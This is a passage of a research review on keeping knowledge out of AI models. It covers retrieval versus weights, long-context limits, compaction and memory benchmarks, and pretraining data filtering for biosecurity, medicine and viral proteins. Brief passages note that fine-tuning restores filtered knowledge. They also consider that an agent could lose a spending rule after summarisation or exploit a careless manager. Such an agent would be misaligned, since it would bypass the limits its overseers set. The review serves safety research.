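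A similar problem affects the finding that the combination works best. An adapter trained on questions and answers gives the model practice at answering questions, whatever facts they cover. To check this, Tang and colleagues trained a general adapter on a mixture of documents and used it with the right passages on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia. Their largest model scored 67% with the passages alone, 73% with the general adapter added and 80% with an adapter trained on those passages instead, so nearly half of the gain came from practice. On another set of multi-hop questions, a smaller model scored higher with the general adapter (47%) than with the adapter trained on the passages (40%).

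Even so, the largest model did better when it was both trained on the material and given it in context than when it was given the material in context alone. The same was true for the long chains in ImplicitHop.

### When a text displaces what the model knows

Having knowledge in both its weights and its context helps a model only if it uses both. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) built the EchoQA benchmark to test this in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*. They checked whether a model could still use the knowledge in its weights when a text supported that knowledge, added to it, contradicted it or was unrelated to it.

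Models tended not to use their knowledge from training when they were given a text. On a set of questions that required combining the two, GPT-4o responded 60% of the time that it did not know the answer. This fell to 27% with an instruction to trust its own knowledge, and to 8% with all the necessary knowledge in the prompt. The reasoning model o1 responded this way 46% of the time, or 35% with the instruction.

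Irrelevant text had a similar effect on GPT-4o, which gave up on 50% of questions when given such text, and on 13% when also told to trust itself. A stronger instruction, "Speak Out Loud", cut this to 0.5%. The instruction resembles the step in Chronos that prompts for memories, and both results suggest that the model still had the knowledge but wasn't using it. o1, which like GPT-4o is now an old model, gave up on only 6% of these questions even without special instructions, so models that reason before answering may be less prone to this error.

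In the dispute over "minor deviations" in a batch of castings, a model that relies only on the text might answer only that the contract doesn't define "minor", even though it learned in training how a coarser grain affects a hot blade.

Models also make the opposite mistake of relying on what they learned in training when the text contradicts it. Cheng and colleagues found this more often with popular subjects, which a model has probably read a lot about. A model that has read thousands of contracts with the usual rule on transport damage could therefore apply that rule to a contract with a different one. Tang and colleagues found that models followed a contradictory passage more reliably when they had both the passage in context and an adapter trained on it.

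A model that never learned contract law doesn't know the usual rules, so it might follow the foundry's unusual terms more faithfully than an ordinary model would. It would also be less likely to notice that a document was out of date or forged.

### Facts that are stored but hard to recall

Knowledge in the weights also has a weakness, because a model may store a fact without being able to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguished such facts from those a model has never stored. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each. To test storage, they gave the model the kind of text where the fact would normally appear, with the fact left out, and checked whether the model could supply it. To test recall, they asked for the fact without that text, in several wordings and in both directions.

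In a summary of *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, Calderon and Yona (2026) report that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts tested. But the models failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when they had to answer immediately, and 11–12% when they could reason first. Larger Gemma 3 models had stored many more facts than smaller ones, though recall failures remained common.

Models had stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones but recalled them much less often. Some of the obscure facts that early models seemed to lack in the PopQA results may therefore have been in their weights, although those models were much smaller and probably did lack many of them. Reversed questions were also harder than direct ones to answer from memory, but not when the model could choose the answer from a list. Part of the reversal curse therefore seems to be difficulty recalling answers that models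 can often recognise.

The 95–98% may be somewhat high, because the surrounding text can contain clues that let a model work out a fact it never stored. The test for recall is also strict, since a model has to answer in both directions. Wikipedia is an unusually favourable source because its contents appear across the web in many wordings, whereas a fact such as a foundry's habit of shipping late in August may not be online at all.

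Reasoning recovered about 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly, and only 5–15% of those they hadn't stored. The second figure roughly indicates how much a model can infer about material missing from its training, at least for single facts about the world. Procurement rules follow an internal logic, so a capable model might infer more of them.

Retrieval also has a second use because recall is difficult. A page on a related subject could help an ordinary model recall something it had learned, even if the page didn't contain the answer. The turbine model would have only what was on the page and whatever it could infer.

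### The training cutoff as an exclusion experiment

Every model's training data stop at some date, which acts as a crude form of training-time exclusion. The cutoff keeps later events out of the weights without anyone having to find and remove material about them. Tests on those events therefore show what a model can do with a subject it could only have read about at runtime.

For news, reading the article made up for most of the missing knowledge. The models that Tang and colleagues tested could answer few questions about events in 2025 from memory, but about two-thirds of them when given the article. The largest model did best, and current models are much larger. The tests also show that the models lacked these facts, which is harder to establish when a developer filters out a subject by hand.

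But a training cutoff removes recent facts and leaves the concepts. One of the news questions asked which bone a singer had fractured. The models' training data already covered fractures, accidents and singers, so they only had to learn the details of this case. A turbine model trained without legal texts would also lack basic legal concepts, so the cutoff tests probably overstate how well the turbine model would handle a contract.

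Software libraries are a closer match to an unfamiliar set of rules, because each has its own commands and required inputs. Liu, Lu and colleagues trained models on a version of the Python library cyclopts that came out after the models' knowledge cutoff. After training on lists of commands and inputs, the 4B model had memorised the lists but could name the input at a given position only 2.7% of the time. This rose to 31% when the training text also described the order of the inputs in ordinary sentences.

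The trained model also picked the right input name from a short list more often, 38% of the time compared with 14% before training and 11% by chance. It is unclear whether it could write working code. It failed a test that required completing a command, but the untrained model also failed that test on standard libraries it had certainly seen, so the cause could be either ignorance of the library or a failure to follow instructions. Programmers normally put a new library's documentation in the prompt, but neither version was tested that way.

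If earlier knowledge of a field makes new material in it easier to learn, a domain-restricted system would be at a further disadvantage. The evidence for this effect is weak. On seven other Python libraries, training improved the model's score by about 11 points whether it had started at 13% or 24%. On the library with the highest starting score, 31%, it gained only 3 points. In *MedKIT*, two models with additional medical training handled the new trial results much like similar general models. But the general models had also been trained on a lot of medical text, so this result is little guide to how a model trained on none would perform.

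Research on AI could provide a cleaner test with a larger model. Researchers could give a model a paper describing a training method newer than its cutoff, and compare it with a copy trained on that paper. A newer model that already knew the method would be a less informative comparison, because it would probably also be more capable in general.

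## How knowledge in context holds up as material grows and tasks follow one another

Comparisons of retrieval and training mostly test a model on one question with a few passages. A purchasing agent's work lasts longer. The turbine model might need the manual, three quotations and a month of email in its context while it negotiates with one foundry, and then have to start again with another foundry next quarter.

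Knowledge in context has three separate limits. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the context window holds up to a million tokens in GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Accuracy often starts to fall well before the window is full. Researchers call the longest input a model can handle to a given standard its effective context length. When the session ends, the model loses whatever the software hasn't saved.

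### Why accuracy falls as the input grows

Part of the reason is arithmetic. In a standard design, each attention head divides its attention among the earlier tokens in shares that add up to 1. Suppose one token matters and n others don't, and the head scores the relevant token s points higher than each of the others. The relevant token's share is then

e^s / (e^s + n)

If a relevant token's attention score is 10 higher than every other token's, it gets 96% of the attention among 1,000 other tokens but only 2% among a million. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) attributes models' trouble with long documents to this dilution. An attention head that widened the gap to about 17 would restore the 96% share among a million tokens, and models can learn to make sharper distinctions, so the limit isn't fixed.

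Distracting passages make it harder for a model to tell which text is relevant. A purchasing file may contain three old versions of the clause on late delivery, each of which looks almost as relevant as the current one. In *XL-DocBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse on longer documents despite their million-token windows. Text cut off at the end of the window could not fully explain the drop, since the models also had to ignore more irrelevant pages.

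A passage's position in the input also affects how much models use it. *Lost in the Middle* (Nelson Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that models made the least use of information in the middle. *General Decision Models* (2026) found the same pattern in two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, in inputs of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

### From finding a sentence to combining many

RULER (2024) tested models on increasingly long inputs and found that the effective context length of most models was rarely more than half the advertised window. NoLiMa (2025) removed an easy clue by using questions that shared few words with the relevant sentence. A comparable question for the turbine model would be who pays for castings damaged on the road, when the contract says only that "risk passes at the foundry gate". *The Cost of Compression* (2026) ran a similar test and found that errors increased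 with the number of facts in the prompt.

Finding text planted in a long input is close to solved. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes RULER, a test of this skill, as largely saturated for frontier models. In a harder test, MRCR, the model must retrieve a particular one of eight very similar items in a long conversation. In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) listed GPT-5.4 at 36.6% on inputs between 512,000 and a million tokens. By September, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% at that length and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

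Combining information from many places is still harder. The GraphWalks test fills the context with a list of links between randomly named points. In June, Agentpedia, a website that covers model releases, reported scores from Anthropic's own tests of Claude Mythos 5. On lists of up to a million tokens, the model scored 97.5 out of 100 at finding the points that linked directly to a given point, but 79.4 at following links outward over several steps. On lists of up to 256,000 tokens, it scored 91.1 at following links over several steps. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, scored almost the same on long lists (97.7 and 80.0), according to *Section 6*, a summary of Anthropic's report on that model.

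Results on ordinary text are similar. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), GPT-5 was given a million characters of text and got both the answer and the supporting evidence right 94% of the time when it needed one piece of evidence, and 81% when it had to combine several. GPT-5 is now an old model, but newer ones also struggle with complexity. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on the easier 128,000-token tasks, then failed badly as tasks of the same length became more complex.

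Qin and colleagues tried to measure what makes a long input hard. They collected 6,550 questions about real documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, and marked the evidence that each answer needed. Scope is the share of the document that this evidence takes up. Dispersion is

irrelevant text between the first and last pieces of evidence / all irrelevant text in the document

If a 100,000-token contract has one relevant clause at token 10,000 and another at token 60,000, the dispersion is about 0.5, and it would be 0 if the clauses were adjacent. Qin and colleagues also measured the length of the longest chain of steps that depend on each other, which they call reasoning depth.

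Qin and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two Qwen models. More evidence, more scattered evidence and longer chains were all associated with lower scores, and extra length did more harm when the evidence was scattered. That decline was small, although the paper calls it sharp. Within a task, going from shorter to longer documents lowered scores by 2.0 percentage points when the evidence was scattered and by 1.1 when it was close together. Questions with a lot of scattered evidence scored about 6.5 points lower than questions with a little evidence in one place. The researchers compared questions within each task, so these figures leave out differences between kinds of task, such as looking up one clause and adding up a year's orders.

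Working out which of last year's 600 orders broke a rule would therefore probably be harder for the turbine model than finding a few clauses in a file of the same length.

### The whole collection or selected passages

A firm could avoid long inputs by retrieving only the best passages, but it might miss one it needs. *When Context Overwhelms* (April 2026) compared long inputs, retrieval and a hybrid of the two. The study gave K2-Think-v2, a reasoning model with a million-token window, 5 to 100 documents, of which up to three-quarters were irrelevant.

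On questions about whole stories, the average F1 score was 0.050 with the hybrid, 0.048 with the full documents and 0.035 with retrieval. On multi-hop questions about Wikipedia, 10.3% of answers contained invented claims with retrieval, slightly fewer than the 12.3% with the full documents. On conversations based on several documents, roughly 20–33% of answers contained invented claims with each of the three approaches, and adding irrelevant documents had no consistent effect.

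These scores are weak evidence of which approach is better, because K2-Think-v2 wrote long answers, and long answers get a low F1 even when they are correct. A 200-word reply that contains all five words of a reference answer gets an F1 of only 0.049, so a score near 0.05 could come from correct but wordy answers or from mostly wrong ones. No answer matched its reference exactly under any condition.

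### Training on long texts may weaken the weights

Developers teach models to handle long inputs by training them on long texts, which may reduce how much the models memorize. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained small models on the same 10 billion tokens of books, cut into pieces of 512 to 32,768 tokens. At all four model sizes, from 20 million to 750 million weights, scores on closed-book questions peaked with pieces of about 2,048 tokens and declined with longer ones.

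Their explanation is that a model has less need to memorise something if it can read it a few pages earlier. They prove that the minimum a model must store in its weights to reach a given accuracy stays the same or falls as its context gets longer, because the model can always ignore the extra text and do what the shorter-context model did. The proof doesn't show that training finds the solution that stores less.

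In a second experiment, Qwen3 models were fine-tuned on questions about health, economics, law and psychology, each with eight documents attached. Models trained with more documents on the right subject later did better when given helpful documents, but worse when given none or misleading ones. A model for turbine work that was trained to rely on its documents might handle an unfamiliar purchasing manual better, but it might also believe a forged one more easily.

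The effect may not carry over to large models. *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025) trained a model with 30 billion weights to reason over long inputs and found no loss on tests of general knowledge. But this training came after the model had learned most of its facts.

### What summaries, notes and memory stores leave out

When a long task approaches the limit of the context window, the software usually asks a model to summarise the work so far, deletes the history and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. Many systems compact long before the window is full, according to *Slipstream* (2026), because accuracy falls as the context grows. A summary typically removes 90–99% of the tokens, and *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) found that what the summary keeps varies from run to run, and varies more when the history is longer.

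No summariser can guarantee that it will keep everything a later question needs. *KVMem* (2026) points out that two different histories can produce the same summary. If a later question has a different answer for each history, a model that has only the summary cannot get both right.

*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) compressed 2,000 facts about drugs into a summary one thirty-seventh as long and tested a model on 20 of them. The model answered 40% correctly and replied that the information was gone for the other 60%. A database of separate entries returned all 20. But in databases and other memory stores, each entry loses its surrounding context, and a search has to find it again.

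Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, measured how well an AI agent can continue a task from a summary of its history. They took 200 tasks that the agent had solved three times out of three and stopped each one partway. Twelve models each summarized the history in a tenth of its length, and the agent continued from each summary. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve.

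The summary's effect depended on where the agent's progress was stored. In web research, where findings existed only in the history, success fell from 53% when the summary came a quarter of the way through to 35% when it came three-quarters of the way through. In programming, success rose from 64% to 86%, since the agent's earlier work was already in the project's files. Some agents failed because the summary left something out and they repeated work until they ran out of steps. Others stopped too early because the summary presented a guess as a settled fact. The step limit probably exaggerates the losses, because the agent was allowed only as many steps as one earlier successful run had taken, and it might sometimes have needed more even with its full history.

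*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found much less damage on longer technical projects. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the software summarised their work after 160,000 tokens or 380,000. The models could reread their own files to recover what a summary had dropped.

Rules were an exception, because they appeared only in the original instructions. Two of the projects were to rebuild an existing program, and the rules prohibited copying it, using the internet and adapting the original. On average, one of these three rules was missing after the first summary and two after the tenth. In records of real programming sessions, summaries omitted instructions on how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

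Forgetting is therefore a poor safeguard against an agent that knows how to make purchases. After several weeks, the turbine model could still have its supplier list and order templates in files, while its summaries no longer include the rule against splitting an order to stay under a spending limit.

### Learning from a sequence of tasks

A new employee learns a firm's unwritten habits over many orders, for example that one manager approves anything marked urgent. Snorkel AI and researchers at Berkeley and Wisconsin tested whether AI systems can do the same with Continual Learning Bench, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. (CL-bench, with the invented legal code, tests a single reading.)

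The benchmark has 301 problems in six sequences:

- fixing 19 faults in one software project
- reporting which radio channels are in use after each of 90 scans
- estimating patients' survival from 20 clinical studies with inconsistent definitions
- answering 40 questions about an unfamiliar database
- playing 120 hands of poker against a program with fixed weaknesses
- forecasting a furniture chain's sales 12 times

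Each sequence has a hidden structure that a system can discover only by working through the problems. In the database, for example, a column called "vrf" records whether a purchase is verified, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The system may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through the sequence, the tables are renamed and some columns change format, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

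A strong model might score well without learning anything along the way. The researchers therefore also ran each system with its history erased after every problem, and calculated

gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 0.40 without its history and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25%.

In the table, a score of 0 is the performance of GPT-5.4 with no history, and 100 is the maximum. The cost covers one run through all six sequences. "Plain context" means the whole history stays in the context. Notepad systems rewrite their notes at each step. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE updates a set of lessons after each problem. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that summarise long conversations.

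| System | Model | Score | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Plain context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Plain context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2 | 19.5% | $49.60 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0 | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| Plain context | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0 | 16.4% | $7.60 |
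| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 6.6 | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2 | 9.4% | $13.30 |
| Plain context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6 | 6.2% | $15.20 |

The best system, which had no special memory, captured only a quarter of the possible improvement and cost about 10 cents per problem. ACE cost twice as much and achieved a third of that gain. According to the paper, stored memories often made results worse because systems overgeneralized from a few cases or kept information that was no longer true.

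The evidence only partly supports the paper's conclusion that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained as much as plain context, and the margin of error on plain context's gain was 9 points. On Snorkel AI's online leaderboard, which still listed the same twelve systems in October 2026, Mem0 is slightly ahead on gain, 22.4% to 18.9%. Notepads and ACE did worse than plain context when each was used with the same model, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with the notepad.

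Learning also varied between sequences. The top system clearly improved at forecasting sales and mapping radio channels, but it learned almost nothing from the clinical studies, the software project or the poker games. The poker result is mildly reassuring, because a system would need a skill similar to finding an opponent's weaknesses from experience to exploit a careless manager. But the models are several generations old, and nobody has published human scores for comparison.

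The researchers also separated what a system carried over to a changed environment from what it learned within a single environment. Right after a change such as the database migration, GPT-5.4 with plain context did about as well as if it had no history. Almost all its gain came from repeated practice under the same conditions.

Plain context performed best in sequences of at most 120 problems. A firm's ten-year purchasing history would not fit in any context window, so a system would have to select from it or summarize it. The benchmark has not yet tested systems that update their weights while running.

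### Ways around these limits

A model can work through a long text in pieces. In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), the text stays outside the context, and the model writes code to search it, split it up and pass pieces to fresh copies of itself. This method handled inputs more than ten times the size of the context window. With GPT-5, it scored a median of 26% higher than compaction at a similar cost. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that dividing a problem this way can exponentially reduce the context a model needs. The proof shows that a suitable division exists, but the model still has to find it.

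Summaries are improving as well. In Chen and colleagues' test, agents finished 51.5% of tasks with summaries by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 65.5% with summaries by the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash. Newer GLM and Qwen models also beat their predecessors, by 5 and 6 points. In OpenAI's coding tool, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes and search its earlier context windows for anything the notes left out. Models are also getting better at using notes. In an Anthropic test with a card game, having files to write in improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as Claude Opus 4.8's.

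Searchable history removes much of the loss from compaction, because nothing is deleted. The model still has to detect that something is missing before it will search. For example, an agent whose summary has dropped a spending rule has little reason to look for one. Combining evidence from across a very large collection also remains difficult, although a model that can write code could often count or sort the records with a program.

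The most far-reaching option is to update the weights during use. *MemDLM* (2026) does this on a small scale by training briefly on the prompt. The models it tested write by filling in blanks instead of going from left to right. They became better at finding facts planted in the input, including in inputs two and four times as long as they were built for, but most of the gain came from using the method in training rather than at runtime.

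If such methods mature, they would undermine training-time exclusion more directly than a longer window does. After handling enough orders, a turbine model that kept its weight updates would have procurement knowledge in its weights, even if its developers had removed that knowledge from the original training data. The developers would then have to control what the model learns in use as well as what it learns before release.

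## Models trained with the material left out

Developers' control over what a model learns before release depends on whether they can keep a subject out of its weights. They can check this by training two models on the same data, except that one model's data leaves out the material on that subject. They then test both models with and without the omitted text in the context. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for a subject in biology in *Deep Ignorance*.

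### A word list, then a classifier

They removed proxy knowledge, which is biosecurity researchers' term for facts that are fairly harmless in themselves but close to what someone would need to know to misuse biology. WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test, measures this knowledge. Its makers also share a collection of 24,453 scientific papers on the same topics.

The filter has two stages:

1. A language model goes through papers from the collection and picks out technical terms that seldom appear in ordinary text, about 6,000 in all. A simple program then searches every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total, stay in the training data without further checks.
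2. A classifier, in this case a small neural network that sorts text into categories, scores each remaining document for how likely it is to contain proxy knowledge. The developers remove every document that scores above a set threshold.

A word list alone would remove a newspaper article that mentions two germs in passing, but the classifier can keep it. The classifier was trained on 198,184 labelled documents. The expert-labelled ones were nearly all scientific papers, so O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite many of them as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same knowledge in other forms. Filtering took a day and a half on 80 chips, and the whole method added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, so computation is not much of an objection to it.

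O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The main phase of training used 500 billion tokens of general web text, and the last phase used 50 billion tokens with more science and instructions. Their strong filter removed every document the word list caught, without using the classifier. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase and 9.4% in the last. Their weak filter did the same in the main phase but added the classifier in the last, where it removed only 5.0%.

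### What the filtered models no longer knew

A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that never shows the model the options together and instead measures the probability it assigns to each answer separately. Random guessing would score about 25% on either version.

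The last column of the table averages four general tests, which cover academic subjects, everyday physical sense and predicting how a text continues.

| Training data | Multiple choice | Each answer scored by itself | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filters did little or no harm elsewhere. The weak filter's gain of almost 2 points on the four general tests may not mean much, because nearly all of it comes from one test, predicting the last word of a passage.

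How much proxy knowledge the filtered models kept depends on the test. When each answer was scored separately, they did no better or only slightly better than chance. On multiple choice they stayed 9 to 10 points above chance, at least half of the unfiltered model's 18-point lead. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account by the group that led the project, describes the best filtered scores as near chance, which understates the multiple-choice results. A model that knows general biology can probably rule out some wrong options without having learned the right one. A turbine model could do the same on a multiple-choice test about procurement, because a general understanding of manufacturing is enough to see that a firm would not pay for castings it has not specified.

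A low score can also mean that a model has stored a fact but cannot recall it. O'Brien and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation for their filtered models. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not change these models' scores on proxy knowledge, whereas models that had learned the material and then had it suppressed quickly recovered it under the same training. The filtered models therefore seem to have lacked most of the knowledge.

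The researchers also tried to go further than leaving material out, by training models on deliberately false documents about the subject. This often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with the concepts to guess better. If so, the remarks about suppliers and rejected batches left in a turbine model's engineering standards might help it a little with procurement, even if they never explain how a purchase works.

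### The same questions with the answer in view

To find out whether the filtered models could use the missing knowledge when they read it, O'Brien and colleagues built a second test:

1. They took the abstracts of 1,000 papers from the WMDP-Bio collection, the kind of paper their filter removes.
2. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from these abstracts. An expert had to be able to answer each question without the abstract. Someone who was not an expert had to find it hard without the abstract and trivial with it.
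3. They put the questions to the filtered and unfiltered models closed-book, then open-book with the abstract in the context.

The filtered model scored close to chance in the closed-book version but came close to the unfiltered model in the open-book version. EleutherAI suggests that a model may do best with the knowledge in both its weights and its context. That would fit the results on the ImplicitHop chains, where models also did best with the facts in both places.

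A second safeguard, circuit breaking, is extra training after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal signals when it processes text on a chosen subject. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering correctly even when the abstract contained the answer. This gives developers of domain-restricted systems a reason to consider safeguards that act on what a model reads as well as on what it learned in training. But no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers first fine-tuned a model on the subject and then gave it the abstract.

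### What the open-book test measures

The researchers had asked for questions that would be trivial with the abstract in view, so a model could answer many of them by finding the relevant sentence and matching it to an option. An equivalent question for the turbine model would be who bears the risk of damage in transit, when the clause that covers this is in its context. Drafting an order that protects the firm is a different kind of task, and the open-book test gives almost no evidence of how well a model would do it.

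The model also did not have to search for the abstract, and EleutherAI compares the setting to perfect retrieval, with no misleading or conflicting text. Abstracts are short, unlike the documents in CL-bench, where GPT-5.1 solved less than a quarter of the tasks.

The filtered models also had background knowledge that a turbine model might lack. O'Brien and colleagues aimed to remove a narrow part of biology and keep the rest, so their models could still learn what cells, genes and infections are. Given an abstract, the models had to pick up a few new facts in a field they partly knew. The turbine model would be missing the basic concepts as well.

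These models, however, were weak by current standards. They had no training in following instructions, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model got half of the original WMDP-Bio questions right. A current frontier model with the same gap in its training would make far better use of a document, so the result is best read as a lower limit. Even a small model with little training can answer simple questions about a subject it has never learned if someone gives it the right page. It is still unknown how much further a strong model could get with a search tool and a week of work.

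O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for the abstract could also read it, so the model would add little to what that person could do. This is somewhat reassuring about human misuse, but less so about an AI system that acts on its own, because the system would do the searching and reading itself.

### Filtering parts of a document

When developers filter whole documents, they can't remove unwanted material without also losing the useful material around it. A standard for turbine castings might have thirty pages on metallurgy and two on how to deal with a supplier whose batch fails inspection. To leave out those two pages, the developers would have to leave out the other thirty as well.

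Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead. They use a classifier to label every token in the training text, then either mask or remove the unwanted ones. The model still sees masked tokens in its input but is not trained to predict them. Removal also replaces the tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

Models can learn a surprising amount from short passages. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, whose training text was in English, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. A model might learn about suppliers in the same way, from a few lines in each of many thousands of engineering standards.

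Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on data filtered to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They varied the amount removed from 3% to 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering out individual tokens consistently harmed biology ability less than filtering out whole documents.

The slowdown from filtering is the ratio of the computation that filtered and unfiltered models need to predict medical text equally well. If the unfiltered model needs a tenth as much training, filtering has slowed learning about medicine 10-fold. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. The models trained on filtered data scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on other subjects. When they answered ordinary health questions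 in their own words, the models trained with token filtering were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model.

Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. This is evidence against the common worry that a more capable model will infer the missing material from the rest of its training data. In this experiment, larger unfiltered models learned much more medicine than smaller ones, and the filtered models fell further behind them as size increased. But even the largest model was tiny compared with a frontier model, and it may have been too weak to infer much.

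The choice between masking and removal may matter for a model that will read documents at runtime. Rathi and Radford note that a masked model might still form useful internal representations of the words it is never trained to predict. If so, a turbine model trained with procurement text masked would probably interpret a purchasing manual better than one trained with that text replaced by placeholders. Developers who are mainly worried about what a model could pick up from documents at runtime would therefore have a reason to prefer removal, although it also leaves gaps in the engineering text.

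### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic got a much weaker result in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%.

They describe this as a 33% reduction, because guessing would score 25%:

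(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 0.33

The filtered model kept two-thirds of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. The drop is too large to be noise, since the margin of error on each score is 0.4 points. But the unfiltered model had learned so little of the material that the experiment is a poor guide to what filtering would do to a stronger model. Tests of general subjects, code and prose showed no significant loss.

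Chen and colleagues compared six methods of identifying harmful documents, testing them on harmful and harmless examples that a language model had written for the purpose. The best method was to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet a description of harmful content and ask it to judge each document. This was too expensive to run on the whole training collection, so they used a small fine-tuned classifier that did almost as well. They also tried having Claude check the documents that the small classifier flagged. Models trained on data filtered this way did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data.

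Chen and colleagues think that the invented documents may have been too unlike real training text, and that harm is hard to define in a short description. Procurement knowledge would be at least as hard to define. An article about a bridge that opened two years late may explain more about how public contracts go wrong than a guide to tendering, and a classifier could easily let it through.

### Filtering a model of proteins

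*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) tested exclusion in models that train on strings of letters standing for the building blocks of proteins. The models learn to fill in hidden letters. The study compared models of 8 million to 3 billion weights trained on data with and without viral proteins. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and anything closely related to them, about 4.8% of the data. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect people, 0.11% of the data.

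One test had the models predict how mutations change a protein and compared their rankings with laboratory results, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Agreement on viral proteins, the excluded material, improved by 0.196 from the smallest unfiltered model to the largest. The filtered models improved by only 0.071, about a third as much. On all other proteins, both groups improved by about 0.23.

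Filtering had more effect on larger models, as it did for Rathi and Radford, but the damage varied widely between virus families. A single family accounted for more than three-quarters of the largest filtered model's drop in performance at filling in hidden letters in viral proteins. For some other families, predictions about mutations hardly changed. The unfiltered models did best on the family that filtering hurt most, and filtering can only remove an ability that a model would otherwise have gained.

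When Maiwald and colleagues left only some viral families out of the training data, the models mostly got worse at those families and not at others. The models seem to have needed examples from a family itself, not just from related families, to do well on it. If knowledge of institutions works like this, a developer could keep a model from learning contract law without also having to leave out every related subject. But proteins from different viral families may have less in common than different areas of business do.

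The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose researchers worked on the study, calls the filter "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Further training on the removed proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model.

Maiwald and colleagues did not test reading at runtime. They warn that filtering may be less effective against some newer protein models, which look up related sequences while they run. They also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so small differences between sizes could be due to chance.

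Leaving data out may also fail to remove knowledge, even when tests of a model's output suggest it is gone. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, excluded the genomes of a large group of viruses. Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests for AI systems, studied models of this kind with several universities and safety groups. They found that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers, where common techniques can recover it.

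### Facts and skills

Excluding facts is probably easier than excluding a skill, because a model can practise much of a skill on permitted material. Hacking, for example, is mostly ordinary programming. To break into a system, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what the programmer overlooked, and write a program that exploits it. A model trained to find and fix faults in software practises most of these steps. A developer who removed descriptions of attacks would still have to keep the programming material, or the model would be useless to programmers.

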